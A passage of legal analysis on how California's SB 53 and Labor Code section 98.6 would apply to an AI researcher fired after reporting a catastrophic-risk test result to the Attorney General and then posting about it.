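Suppose the researcher sends the California Attorney General an unpublished test result suggesting that a model poses a catastrophic risk. A week later, the researcher publishes a post about the result, with a disclaimer that the views are personal. The company fires the researcher the next day and says the post was the reason.

SB 53 protects the report but not the post, so the researcher has to show that the report contributed to the dismissal. This requires showing that the company knew about the report, which it may not have, because officials initially keep the researcher's identity confidential. If the company didn't know, the claim under SB 53 fails because the report can't have influenced its decision.

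The company may learn about the report from the post. If the researcher wrote "I reported this to the Attorney General last week", managers knew about the report before they made the decision. That alone doesn't prove that the report affected the decision, but an internal message such as "first the Attorney General, now this" probably would. If the report also alleged a violation of law, section 98.6 of the Labor Code might help the researcher. Since 2024, it has presumed retaliation when an employer acts against an employee within 90 days of certain protected activity. The company could rebut that presumption with evidence that the post was the real reason.

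If the researcher passes the first step, the company must prove that it would have fired them for the post alone. Its chances depend heavily on what the post said. If the researcher published the test result, as in post C, the company can cite a serious breach of the confidentiality agreement, and it will probably win if it has always dismissed people for similar leaks. If the researcher wrote only that they had reported a serious concern and could not give details, the company has a much weaker reason. A jury might not find it highly probable that the company would have fired an employee over a vague post that revealed no secrets.

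The disclaimer can help at this stage by removing one independent reason for the dismissal. Without it, the company could also say that the researcher had spoken on its behalf without permission, and could cite a social media policy that forbids this. The disclaimer would help most if the researcher had kept the test result out of the post.
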